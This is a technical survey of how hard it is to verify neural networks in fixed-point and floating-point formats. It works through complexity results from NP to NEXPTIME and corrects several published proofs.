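The general question, whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, is the subset-sum problem. Subset sum is NP-complete, so verifying linear networks in a finite format is NP-hard. This proof requires the bit-width to grow with the number of inputs, because subset sum is hard only when the numbers are long. If the running total has only 8 bits, it can take at most 256 values, and a program can go through the inputs one at a time and record which values are reachable.

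A linear network with many outputs can be hard to verify even with very few bits. Suppose the three outputs are x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₃, and the query requires all of them to equal 1. The only real-number solution sets every input to 1/2, so no whole-number solution exists. The general version of this query is the exact cover problem, which is to select sets from a list so that every element appears in exactly one selected set. The network has one input per set and one output per element, and a weight is 1 if the set contains the element and 0 otherwise. Exact cover is NP-complete even when each set has three elements and no element belongs to more than three sets. In that case no output exceeds 3, so three bits are enough.

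The same thing happens in ReLU networks once the activation pattern is fixed. The remaining problem is a linear program in exact arithmetic, but in a finite format it is a search over the representable inputs, which can itself be NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. This result does not carry over to finite formats, because the linear networks above are hard to verify even though they have no ReLU neurons.

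Alsmann and colleagues compare this to the step from linear programming, which takes polynomial time, to mixed-integer programming, which is NP-complete. They also conclude that sound verifiers for quantised networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over existing tools for real arithmetic, but their theorems don't establish this. Two NP-complete problems can be translated into each other in polynomial time, but the translation can make a query longer. It also doesn't cover special cases such as linear networks, where verification is harder in the finite format unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

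Restricting only some of the numbers to a finite list can also affect how hard verification is. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* studies backdoor triggers, patches of pixels that make a network choose a particular class whatever the rest of the image contains. The network computes exactly, but the pixels of the patch come from a finite list. Deciding whether a trigger exists is then complete for a class between NP and PSPACE that contains questions of the form "is there an a such that for every b…".

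The hardness proof encodes a variable u as a pixel with value 0 or 1. If the pixel could take any real value, an attacker could set it to 1/2, where the gadgets for "u" and "not u" both output 0. The clause (u or not u or u) would then evaluate to false, even though it is true whether u is 0 or 1. The proof therefore does not work for real-valued patches, and it is not known whether that version of the problem is equally hard.

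### When a verifier can try every input

A network with d inputs of b bits each has at most 2^(bd) possible inputs, and running it on any one of these takes polynomial time. For small b and d, running the network on every possible input is a complete verification method that reproduces the rounding exactly.

| Inputs | Bits per input | Number of possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 8 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
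| 2 | 32 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 784 | 1 | about 10^236 |
| 784 | 8 | 2^6272, or about 10^1888 |

The networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, have five inputs. At 8 bits per input and a million runs per second, trying every input would take about 13 days. For a classifier of 784-pixel images, trying every input is infeasible even at one bit per pixel.

In exact arithmetic, the closest equivalent is to try every region in which the network is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* analyses this method for networks with several hidden layers. The method splits the input space where the neurons of the first hidden layer switch, splits the resulting regions again for each later layer, and then solves linear programs in each final region. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the running time is about n^(hd) times a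 polynomial in the size of the query.

The two methods scale differently. For two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, n^(hd) is 10,000. With five such layers it is 10^20, but there are still 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit inputs. Going from 8 to 32 bits raises the number of pairs to about 1.8 × 10^19 but doesn't change the number of regions.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if it can be solved in a running time such as 2^d · n, where d affects only a multiplier, rather than n^d, where d affects the power of n. If d is the number of network inputs and the bit-width is constant, trying every combination of input values achieves this. With 8 bits, the running time is 256^d times a polynomial that does not depend on d. For exact arithmetic, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that no algorithm with this kind of running time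 exists even for one hidden layer, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. A constant bit-width therefore makes verification easier in this sense, although trying every combination is practical only for very small d.

The hardness proof needs a bit-width that grows with the size of the problem. It starts from a graph whose nodes are coloured with k colours, and the problem is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The network has k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. The proof labels the nodes with numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so that each sum identifies a pair of nodes. With N nodes, these labels can grow to about N³ and so take about 3 log₂ N bits. An 8-bit input can distinguish at most 256 nodes, so the construction fails for large graphs. If the format grows to 3 log₂ N bits,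 the number of possible inputs, 2^(bd), becomes N^(3d), and trying every input loses its advantage.

The same paper also proves that exact verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited, because layers can fold the input range repeatedly. A ReLU layer can map x to 2x below 1/2 and to 2 − 2x above it, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and 30 such folds produce more than a billion linear pieces. An 8-bit input has only 256 values however deep the network is. If the bit-width may grow with the network, verification with one input becomes hard again, because a deep network can extract the input's bits one by one and use them as truth values. Trying every possible input takes polynomial time only if b times d grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

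Goyal and Dutta found another easy case with one free number. They consider a binarised network and an attacker who covers a rectangle of an image with a single colour c, which may be any real number. The weighted sum of each neuron in the first hidden layer then has the form mc + q, so the neuron switches at most once as c increases. Later layers receive only −1s and +1s, so their neurons can switch only at values of c where a first-layer neuron does. A 5 × 5 rectangle has 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, and with 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, each position has at most 100 switching points.

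The printed algorithm tests every switching point and one value below the lowest. It can miss a violation, because a neuron whose sum decreases as c increases outputs +1 at its switching point and −1 immediately above it. The algorithm should also test one value in each gap between neighbouring switching points and one above the highest. The example then needs at most 201 values per position, or 115,776 runs of the network in total, so the theorem that this problem can be solved in polynomial time still holds.

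For graph networks, *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* lists as an open question how the complexity of verification depends on the bit-width as a parameter.

### What if the bit-width is exponentially large?

Alsmann and colleagues also state that verification with linear specifications is NP-complete for dynamically quantised networks, whose bit-width is written in binary. NP-hardness follows as before from a format with a few bits. The proof of membership in NP has gaps when the bit-width is exponential in the length of the query.

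The proof rounds all the weights to the given format, guesses an input, and runs the network on it. Alsmann and colleagues note that this assumes the rounding takes polynomial time. But a query can use a few dozen binary digits to specify the weight 1/3 and a format with 1,048,576 fractional bits, and the rounded weight then takes more than a million digits to write out.

The proof also needs an offending input of polynomial length, and it shows that one exists using the theorem that a solvable linear program has a short solution. That theorem is about exact arithmetic, and a short rational solution may not be a number in the format. In the subset-sum example, the linear program has the short solution (1, 1, 3/7), but the network with whole-number inputs has no solution. Fixing the activation pattern also doesn't make the quantised network linear, because it still rounds after every operation.

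A simple query shows that offending inputs can be exponentially long. Suppose the input condition is x = 1/3 and every output is forbidden. The only number in the format that meets the input condition is 1/3 rounded to the given number of fractional bits. Its binary expansion is 0.010101… to the last available digit, and writing it as a fraction in lowest terms doesn't shorten it. The answer to the query is "yes", but the only offending input has over a million digits.

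This does not disprove the theorem, because a witness can take other forms. Here "1/3, rounded" is a short description of the input. Alsmann and colleagues show how to find a single digit of a rounded fraction without writing out the rest. The i-th binary digit of 1/3 after the point depends only on the remainder of 2^(i−1) divided by 3, and repeated squaring gives that remainder quickly even if i has many digits. But the values in later layers are rounded sums and products of such numbers, and the proof does not show that these also have short descriptions that a computer can check quickly.

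Many queries avoid the problem because their inequalities can be met with some margin. If an offending input to the exact network meets every inequality with a margin, then nearby inputs with fewer digits also meet them, and with enough bits the rounding errors are too small to break any of them.

The difficult queries are those where the exact network lies on the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, the answer to the earlier query about h = relu(x/3) and y = relu(3h) alternates with each added fractional bit. It is "no" with 1,048,576 fractional bits and "yes" with 1,048,577. The linear program for the exact network is the same in both cases, so solving it cannot determine which answer is correct.

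If the bit-width is at most polynomial in the length of the rest of the query, as it is for every format in practical use, none of these gaps arises. A computer can write out the rounded weights and the input in full, and the proof for quantised networks applies directly, so the problem is NP-complete.

For exponential bit-widths, the argument shows that the problem is NP-hard. It also shows that the problem is in NEXPTIME, because a nondeterministic machine can guess the whole input and run the network on it in exponential time. In the fixed-point case, the upper bound would improve to PSPACE if a method that Alsmann and colleagues developed for bit-vector specifications is correct and extends to linear conditions. Their method reads numbers digit by digit instead of storing them. Membership in NP remains unproved.

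## Why is one version of the quantised problem PSPACE-hard?

For ordinary feedforward networks, every lower bound so far has been NP-hardness. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved a higher one in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, the conference version of their 2020 report. They showed that verification is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications when the query states the bit-width as a binary number. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory.

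The theorem covers fixed-point networks whose output condition is a bit-vector specification, and it holds without an input condition. Each neuron in this model divides its weighted sum by 2^s and rounds down, which shifts the binary digits s places to the right and drops the last s. Both s and the bit-width are written in binary in the query, so a shift of a million places takes only 20 digits.

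PSPACE-hardness is only a lower bound. Henzinger and colleagues add that the problem is in NEXPTIME, because an input is at most exponentially longer than the query, but they leave its exact complexity open. Alsmann and colleagues say that Henzinger and colleagues' paper is widely misunderstood and stress that it does not prove PSPACE-completeness.

### Truth tables stored in numbers

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula puts "for all" or "there is" in front of each variable, and the order of these can change the answer. For example, "for all x₁ there is an x₂ that differs from x₁" is true, because x₂ can be the opposite of x₁. Swapping the order gives "there is an x₂ such that, for all x₁, x₂ differs from x₁", which is false because no single value differs from both true and false.

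A variable after "for all" is universal, and a variable after "there is" is existential. The value of an existential variable may depend on the universal variables before it. A truth table can list its value for each combination of theirs, with 2^k entries for k universal variables.

The reduction gives every neuron 2^k bits, one for each combination, and the query states this width in only k + 1 binary digits. For three universal variables, the bits look like this:

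| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First universal variable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second universal variable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third universal variable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is one combination, and each row is a single number inside the network. These numbers are exponentially long, so the query cannot list their digits and the network has to compute them.

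The network starts from the number whose digits are all 1. To build the second row, it shifts 11111111 by two places to get 00111111 and by four places to get 00001111, then subtracts the second result from the first to get 00110000. It shifts this by four places to get 00000011 and adds the two to get 00110011. Longer patterns need more copying, but each copying step doubles the part already filled. For 20 universal variables, 19 steps are enough to fill a million digits.

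The all-ones number is an input, so the output condition must check that it has the right value. Henzinger and colleagues require the first digit to be 1 and every 1 to be followed by another 1, which the condition checks by comparing the number with a copy shifted by one place. They say the condition cannot contain the all-ones number directly because the number is exponentially long. But the specification language has a bitwise NOT, so "NOT 0" expresses it in two symbols.

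Each existential variable has its own input, which holds the variable's truth table. If u universal variables come before it, the table has 2^u entries. The output condition requires all digits of the input after the table to be 0, and the network copies the table until the copies fill all 2^k positions.

The copying stops an existential variable from depending on universal variables that come after it. For example, in a formula that begins "for all a there is an e such that for all b", the patterns for a and b are 0101 and 0011. The table for e has two entries, p and q, which the network repeats as pqpq. Positions 1 and 3 both have a = 0 and differ only in b, and e is p in both.

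The last part of the output condition is the formula itself, with its logical connectives replaced by bitwise AND, OR and NOT. It evaluates the formula at all 2^k positions at once and requires every digit of the result to be 1. The answer to the query is therefore "yes" exactly when some choice of truth tables makes the formula true for every combination of the universal variables.

The whole query stays short because each variable needs at most 2k + 4 neurons, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each shift takes at most about k digits to write. Only the offending input, which contains the truth tables, can be exponentially long.

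### The reduction with two-bit numbers

With one universal variable, each neuron holds two bits. Position 1 stands for "x₁ is false" and position 2 for "x₁ is true", so the pattern for x₁ is 01. To compute this pattern, the network shifts 11 by one place to get 01 and by two places to get 00, then subtracts the second result from the first.

In "for all x₁ there is an x₂", x₂ has a two-entry table, which can be any of the four two-bit numbers. In "there is an x₂ for all x₁", the table has only one entry, so the input is 00 or 10. The network adds a copy of the input shifted one place to the right, which turns 10 into 11 and leaves 00 unchanged.

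| x₂ | "x₁ differs from x₂" at each position | For all x₁ there is an x₂ | There is an x₂ for all x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | possible, fails | possible, fails |
| 01 | 00 | possible, fails | impossible |
| 10 | 11 | possible, succeeds | impossible |
| 11 | 10 | possible, fails | possible, fails |

The first statement is true because x₂ = 10 gives 11. The second is false because neither 00 nor 11 does.

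The same example reveals a misprint in the full proof. The appendix to the technical report gives the two shifts for a universal variable as 2^u and 2^(2u) places, but the second should be 2^(u+1). For x₁, u is 0, so both printed shifts are one place and the subtraction gives 00 instead of 01. With x₁ false at both positions, the choice x₂ = 11 would pass, and the query would return "yes" for the false statement.

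The proof has two smaller slips. A copying shift printed as u + j should be 2^(u+j), and the correctness argument wrongly sets the all-ones input to 0. With these corrections, the proof works.

### What a short bit-width does to a logic

The specification language comes from research on bit-vector logics, which engineers use to check hardware and software. In *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics* (2015), Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere extended their 2012 work on binary bit-widths into a classification of these logics. For each logic, the question is whether some choice of bit-vectors makes a quantifier-free formula true.

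If the widths in the formula are written in unary, the formula can be expanded into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, so the problem is NP-complete even with addition and multiplication. If the widths are written in binary, the complexity depends on which operations the formula may use.

| Operations allowed besides bitwise ones and equality | Widths in unary | Widths in binary |
|---|---|---|
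| None | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Shift by one place | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Shift by any constant number of places | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| All common operations | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

The purely bitwise language stays in NP because none of its operations connects one bit position with another. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere use this to shorten the numbers in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*. Suppose a formula contains ten equalities between million-bit terms, and no constants except 0. A false equality stays false as long as we keep one position where its two sides differ, and removing positions never makes a true equality false. Ten bits are therefore enough to preserve the truth of the formula. Other constants need some extra steps, but the same idea works.

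A shift breaks this argument because removing a position changes which digits are next to each other. Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that the complexity depends on how far apart two digits can be and still affect each other directly. With shifts by one place, a computer can read the numbers digit by digit and store only the previous digits and a position counter, so polynomial memory is enough. With a shift of 500,000 places, the same method would need to store 500,000 digits.

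Addition resembles the one-place shift because it only passes a carry from each position to the next. The problem stays in PSPACE when that logic is extended with addition, comparisons and multiplication by constants, but not when it is extended with general multiplication, because multiplying by a power of two can produce a shift of any length.

### The network supplies the missing shift

The specification language for networks has no shift operation, but a network can perform one. A neuron with one input, a weight of 1 and a shift of s places outputs its input shifted right by s places. If the network outputs both the original number and the shifted one, the bitwise condition can compare them.

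This makes the 2021 version of the problem harder than its theorem states. Kovásznai and colleagues prove their NEXPTIME result from formulas that list, for each existential variable, the universal variables it may depend on. An example is "for all a and b there are c, which depends only on a, and d, which depends only on b". Ordinary quantifiers cannot express this, because any variable placed after both a and b may depend on both.

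A small change adapts the 2021 reduction to such formulas. Each existential variable gets a free table with all 2^k entries, and the network no longer copies anything into it. The network now also outputs shifted versions of the table, which the condition uses to rule out forbidden dependencies.

In the example, the patterns for a and b are 0101 and 0011. To stop c from depending on b, the condition requires c and a copy of c shifted by two places to agree wherever b is 1. This makes c's third entry equal its first and its fourth equal its second. To stop d from depending on a, the condition requires d and a copy of d shifted by one place to agree wherever a is 1, so d's second entry equals its first and its fourth equals its third. In general, a universal variable with u others before it needs a shift of 2^u places, which takes u + 1 digits to write in the query.

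The problem is therefore NEXPTIME-hard. It also lies in NEXPTIME, so it is NEXPTIME-complete, which settles the exact complexity that Henzinger and colleagues left open. It follows that the problem is outside NP, even if NP equals PSPACE.

That result depends on shifts that the query specifies separately. Alsmann and colleagues define dynamically quantised networks without these shifts but cite the 2021 theorem as proof that this version is PSPACE-hard. The 2021 reduction does not directly apply to this version. With 20 universal variables, it needs a shift of 524,288 places. Replacing that shift with a weight would require the value 1/2^524288, whose denominator has more than half a million binary digits. Replacing it with a chain of neurons that each halve their input would take 524,288 layers.

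The theorem still holds in their model because one-place shifts are enough, and a weight of 1/2 provides them. Fröhlich and colleagues translate ordinary quantified formulas into bitwise conditions and one-place shifts. These conditions make the patterns of the universal variables behave like the digits of a counter that runs through all 2^k combinations, with the first universal variable changing most slowly. An existential variable may change from one position to the next only where a universal variable quantified before it changes.

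To turn this into a verification query, we can use a network that outputs each input and half of that input. The format needs a spare digit at the end, which the condition requires to be 0 in every input so that halving is always exact. The condition also has to leave the sign bit and the spare digit out of its comparisons, and it can do this by using one more input as a mask. The network has a single layer of neurons with one input each, and it never rounds or overflows.

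### Is quantisation or the specification to blame?

The two groups disagree about why this version is harder. Henzinger and colleagues point out that satisfiability of the bit-vector specification alone is in NP, and conclude that "the additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks". Alsmann and colleagues reply that the added hardness comes from the richer specification language, which can describe non-convex sets, not from quantisation.

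The known cases make it possible to test both explanations:

| Network | Bit-width | Specification | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | binary | bit-vector | NP-complete |
| Exact | none | linear | NP-complete |
| Quantised | unary | linear | NP-complete |
| Quantised | unary | bit-vector | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised | binary | linear | NP-complete as published, but the proof of membership in NP has gaps |
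| Dynamically quantised | binary | bit-vector | PSPACE-hard |

The 2021 argument establishes that the specification alone does not explain the hardness, since adding a network raises the complexity. The increase need not come from quantisation, because verifying a quantised network against the same kind of specification stays in NP when its weights are written out in full. The paper also compares exact networks under linear specifications with quantised networks under bit-vector specifications and widths written in binary. That comparison changes the arithmetic, the specification language and the encoding of the width at once, so it cannot show which of them matters.

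The 2026 explanation fits the last two rows, which differ only in the specification. But the fourth and sixth rows both use bit-vector specifications and differ in how the query gives the width. The fourth row, one of Alsmann and colleagues' own theorems, shows that a rich specification language is not enough to take the problem out of NP. Non-convexity is not enough either, because exact verification stays in NP when conditions join linear inequalities with "or".

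The PSPACE-hardness proofs use a rich specification, a compactly written bit-width, and a network that moves digits from one position to another. Going by the published theorems, neither of the first two makes verification PSPACE-hard by itself. If the network only copies its inputs, the problem reduces to satisfiability of the bitwise language, which is in NP.

The fifth row leaves some doubt about the 2026 explanation. That explanation would be wrong if someone proved that verifying dynamically quantised networks is harder than NP under linear specifications, because a briefly stated width would then be enough to cause the extra hardness without the rich specification language.

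In the version with a spare digit, the finite format matters because it gives each number a fixed and possibly enormous set of digits, and the specification can set conditions on each digit separately. Rounding errors are not the source of the difficulty in this version, because every calculation is exact.

### Eight-bit networks and robustness queries

Verifying an ordinary quantised network stays in NP under both kinds of specification, so in terms of complexity classes an 8-bit network is no harder to verify than an exact one. The reduction needs 2^k bits for k universal variables, so an 8-bit format allows only three, a 32-bit format five and a 64-bit format six. Three universal variables have only eight combinations of values, and a program can write out a separate copy of the formula for each. The theorem's hardness result depends on letting the bit width grow without limit.

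The theorem does not help explain why tools for quantised networks handle much smaller networks than tools for exact ones do, although Henzinger and colleagues use it that way. The quantised networks concerned use few bits. Henzinger and colleagues give 4 to 8 as typical and used 6 in their own experiments.

Their paper also gives a more plausible reason. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU has two linear pieces, which suit linear programming. In fixed-point arithmetic, its graph is a staircase, and the number of steps can double with each added bit. Methods based on linear programming therefore become very inefficient, even though the complexity class is the same.

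The theorem does not cover ordinary robustness queries at any bit-width, because their conditions are linear. A bit-vector specification can express them, but it only has to check one sign bit per inequality, whereas the hardness proofs rely on comparing exponentially many digits of several outputs at once. The proven lower bound for robustness queries is still NP-hardness, and they are also in NP at every bit-width in practical use.

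## Is floating-point harder to verify than fixed-point?

The published evidence that floating-point arithmetic may be harder to verify than fixed-point depends on an error in a proof. It concerns the version of the problem that is PSPACE-hard, which covers dynamically quantised networks with bit-vector specifications. Alsmann and colleagues state that this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic, and also for floating-point arithmetic if the number of exponent bits is constant. For floating-point arithmetic in general, they prove only that it is in NEXPTIME. The error is in their fixed-point proof, and correcting it removes the contrast between the two arithmetics.

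### Reading numbers one digit at a time

An offending input for such a network can have millions of digits, so a computer with polynomial memory cannot store it. Alsmann and colleagues avoid storing it by using a finite automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads a sequence of symbols. Each symbol contains the binary digits at one position in every input and output, and the sequence starts with the least significant position. The automaton should accept a sequence exactly when the network turns those inputs into those outputs.

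Addition shows why this can work. Suppose a neuron adds x₁ = 1.25 and x₂ = 0.75:

| Position | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry from the previous position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The automaton can check each digit of the sum using only the two digits above it and the carry, however long the numbers are.

A state of the full automaton contains four kinds of information:

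- a position counter, which needs 21 binary digits if the numbers have 1,048,576 digits
- the current carry for each weighted sum
- a guess, for each neuron, about whether it is on or off
- a guess, for each rounding, about whether it adds 1 to the last digit, together with a running record of the part that the format drops

The automaton has to guess because it needs some information before it can read it. If a neuron's sum is negative, ReLU outputs 0 in every position, but the automaton reads the sign last. It therefore guesses the activation pattern at the start and checks it against the signs at the end. It accepts if some combination of guesses passes every check. With rounding to nearest, for example, a guess of "add 1" passes only if the dropped part is at least half a unit in the last place.

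A second automaton checks the bit-vector specification. For an equality between two bitwise terms, it evaluates both at each position and uses one bit to record whether they have agreed so far. Running the two automata side by side gives an automaton that accepts exactly the offending inputs, together with their outputs.

This automaton has too many states to list, since the on/off guesses for 1,000 neurons alone give 2^1000 combinations. But each state is short, and a fast program can check whether one state can follow another. A computer can therefore guess the next digits and the next state, check the step, and erase the old state. Alsmann and colleagues take this method from 1983 work by Galperin and Wigderson on very large graphs with short descriptions. Guessing does not enlarge the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory, so the search is in PSPACE.

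### Finding a distant digit of a weight

The automaton also needs the digits of the weights. A rounded weight can be too long to fit in a state, so the automaton computes each digit when it needs it.

The method is long division without the intermediate steps. The i-th binary digit of p/q after the point depends on the remainder r when p · 2^(i−1) is divided by q. The digit is 1 if 2r is at least q, and 0 otherwise. For 1/3, the first remainder is 1, so 2r is 2, which is less than 3, and the first digit is 0. The second remainder is 2, so 2r is 4, which is at least 3, and the second digit is 1.

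The millionth digit depends on the remainder when 2^999,999, a number with more than 300,000 decimal digits, is divided by 3. Modular exponentiation avoids writing the number out by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time. The remainders of 2, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on are 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Because 999,999 is odd, the product that makes up 2^999,999 includes the first of these, so the remainder is 2 and the millionth digit is 1. The calculation takes about 20 squarings.

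### Why floating-point addition needs more memory

In floating-point arithmetic, digits in the same position of two significands can have different place values. Before adding two numbers, a computer therefore has to shift the significand of the smaller one right by the difference between their exponents.

In a binary format that stores four digits after the point of the significand, 11 is 1.0110 × 2³ and 1.625 is 1.1010 × 2⁰. To add them, the computer first rewrites 1.625 as 0.0011010 × 2³. The sum is 1.1001010 × 2³, which rounds to 1.1001 × 2³, or 12.5. Each digit of the smaller number's significand is added to the digit three places further along in the larger one's, so an automaton that reads both significands together has to remember three digits.

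Fixing the number of exponent bits limits this shift. For example, 8 exponent bits give 256 exponent codes, so the shift is at most 255 places. A state then has room for 255 digits per neuron, however long the significand is. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of exponent bits is constant.

Two details of their proof need correcting. The proof reserves space for as many digits as there are exponent bits, which is 8 here, but it needs space for 255. It also uses the number of exponent bits to limit how far the leading digit can move after an operation. But subtracting 1.0000 from 1.0001 leaves 0.0001, whose leading 1 must move four places, and it can move much further with longer significands. The correct limit is the range of exponents, because a result too small for that range underflows. Both limits are still constant, so the conclusion holds.

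If the query also sets the number of exponent bits, the shift can be exponentially long and the digits no longer fit in a state. Alsmann and colleagues instead guess the whole input, which gives only the NEXPTIME bound. They leave open whether another method could lower the bound to PSPACE, or whether alignment could be used to prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

### Do the two bounds concern the same problem?

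Alsmann and colleagues prove only the upper bound in their PSPACE-completeness claim. They take the lower bound from Henzinger and colleagues, who define the problem differently:

| | Henzinger and colleagues | Alsmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | whole numbers | fractions p/q, which the format then rounds |
| Shifts | stated separately, in binary | none |
| Rounding | once per neuron | after every operation |

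The published lower and upper bounds therefore apply to different problems. The 2021 problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so the upper bound cannot hold for it unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME. The lower bound does transfer to fixed-point networks with rational weights, because a weight of 1/2 provides the one-place shifts that the proof needs.

A weight of 1/2 does not do this in floating-point arithmetic, because halving a number lowers its exponent by 1 and leaves the significand unchanged. Alsmann and colleagues describe the lower bound as independent of the arithmetic, but Henzinger and colleagues prove it only for fixed-point networks.

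Addition can shift the stored digits instead. Adding 2 to the binary number 1.0110 gives 11.0110, which the format stores as 1.1011 × 2. The stored digits change from 0110 to 1011 as they move one place to the right, behind the old leading 1. The lower bound therefore also holds for floating-point networks, even with a constant number of exponent bits.

### How a weight of 1/3 produces a long shift

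The fixed-point theorem appears to need a different lower-bound proof, and its upper bound is also wrong, because rounding a weight can produce long shifts that the query is too short to write as weights. This argument and the one below about long exponents are original checks that have not been peer-reviewed.

Suppose a network has hidden neurons relu(x/3) and relu(x), and its output is relu(x) − 3·relu(x/3). In exact arithmetic, the output is 0 for every non-negative x. In a fixed-point format with 4 fractional bits, the weight 1/3 becomes 5/16. For x = 11, the first hidden neuron is then 55/16, and the output is 11 − 165/16 = 11/16, which is the input's binary value 1011.0000 shifted four places right to 0000.1011.

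The same thing happens for every even number f of fractional bits. The stored weight is too small by 1/(3 · 2^f), so the output is x/2^f for any whole number x that fits in the format. No other rounding occurs, because a whole number times the stored weight is a multiple of 1/2^f. With f = 1,048,576, the query is only a few dozen digits long, but the network shifts x by more than a million binary places.

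No automaton with short states can check this network. In the small example, the automaton reads the output digits 1011 while the digits of x are still 0000, and must store them until it reaches the matching digits of x four positions later. Four binary digits have 16 possible values, so it needs at least 16 states. With f = 1,048,576 and equally many integer bits, it needs at least 2^1,048,576 states, and recording which state it is in takes more than a million bits of memory.

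The mistake is that Alsmann and colleagues limit each carry to roughly the number of inputs times the largest weight, whatever the bit-width. This limit is correct if the weights are short whole numbers. But 1/3 is stored as the whole number (2^f − 1)/3 divided by 2^f, and multiplying by that whole number can produce carries about as long as the number itself. Fröhlich and colleagues stay within PSPACE when they multiply by constants because the constants in their formulas are written out in full, so the number of doublings never exceeds the length of the formula.

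The long shift also makes the fixed-point problem NEXPTIME-hard. The proof encodes a run of a nondeterministic computer that takes 2^n steps and uses 2^n memory cells. It writes the successive memory contents one after another as the digits of very long whole numbers, with one number for each symbol a cell may contain. One-place shifts line up neighbouring cells, and if f is 2^n, the long shift lines up each cell with the same cell one step later. A cell's contents after a step depend only on the previous contents of that cell and its neighbours, so a bitwise condition can check every step at once. A counter like the one in the PSPACE-hardness proof marks where each set of memory contents begins and ends.

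The query needs only about n digits to state f and about 2n to state the total bit-width. The problem is also in NEXPTIME, so it is NEXPTIME-complete. The claim that verification with fixed-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete is therefore false unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME.

The automaton does work if the format can store every weight exactly in a few digits, as with 1/2 or 5/16, because the carries then stay short. It also works if the format has few integer bits. The error in a stored weight is less than 1/2^f, so the error it causes in a product depends mainly on the integer part of x, which is then short enough to fit in a state.

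The result for floating-point networks with a constant number of exponent bits also still holds. The stored weight and the product are each wrong by at most about one unit in the last place, and the automaton can track an error that small.

For linear specifications too, the automaton gives a PSPACE bound in fixed-point arithmetic only under one of the two restrictions. Without them, NEXPTIME remains the best upper bound at exponential bit-widths.

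### Long exponents are just as hard

The automaton fails for general floating-point arithmetic because of the alignment step, which can also be used to prove a lower bound. Adding 2^s to a number between 1 and 2 moves its stored digits s places to the right if the significand is long enough. But a shift of a million places needs a power of two with a million digits, which cannot be listed in the query as a weight or a bias.

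An input can hold such a number, because floating-point formats store a power of two by its exponent. The specification then has to force the input to have the right value, and a bitwise OR is enough to do so. These are the exponent codes in float32:

| Number | Exponent code |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10000001 |
| 8 | 10000010 |
| 4 OR 8, which is 16 | 10000011 |
| 32 | 10000100 |
| 16 OR 32, which is 256 | 10000111 |

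The condition can fix the first input at 2 and require each later input to equal the OR of the previous one and its double, which the network supplies. For a number in this sequence, that OR equals its square, so the inputs are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. After 20 steps the value is 2^1,048,576, which fits in a format with 22 exponent bits.

Adding these inputs to other numbers gives shifts of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 places and so on. The NEXPTIME-hardness proof for the 2021 problem uses these same shifts, so it also works here. If this argument is right, the general floating-point problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which settles the question Alsmann and colleagues left open.

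| Arithmetic, with bit-vector specifications and widths in binary | Alsmann and colleagues | With the arguments above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Floating-point, constant number of exponent bits | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point in general | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |

In both arithmetics, the harder cases use formats that can represent numbers with exponentially many digits before the binary point. Fixed-point needs exponentially many integer bits to do this, but floating-point needs only a modest number of exponent bits.

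### Standard formats

Floating-point and fixed-point verification have the same complexity when the bit-width is constant, as it is in any one standard format such as float32. For example, verification is NP-complete for both 32-bit floating-point and 32-bit fixed-point networks.

Alsmann and colleagues defend assuming a constant exponent width by pointing to hardware that varies the precision but keeps the range the same. For example, float32 and the shorter bfloat16 both have 8 exponent bits, but they store 23 and 7 significand bits respectively. In the IEEE 754 standard, however, exponent width grows with precision. Its 32-, 64- and 128-bit formats have 8, 11 and 15 exponent bits, and its rule for longer formats would give a 1,048,576-bit format 67 of them. If precision grows without limit in this way, the general case applies.

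One arithmetic may still be much harder for a tool to handle than the other. Henzinger and colleagues describe verification methods for IEEE floating-point arithmetic as extremely inefficient, and say this is why researchers have concentrated on the exact version of the network. A tool that reproduces floating-point arithmetic has to model alignment and rounding at each addition, and it needs the order of the additions. These details don't change the complexity class for a standard format, but they can make the solver's formula much larger.

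## When does the arithmetic decide whether any algorithm exists?

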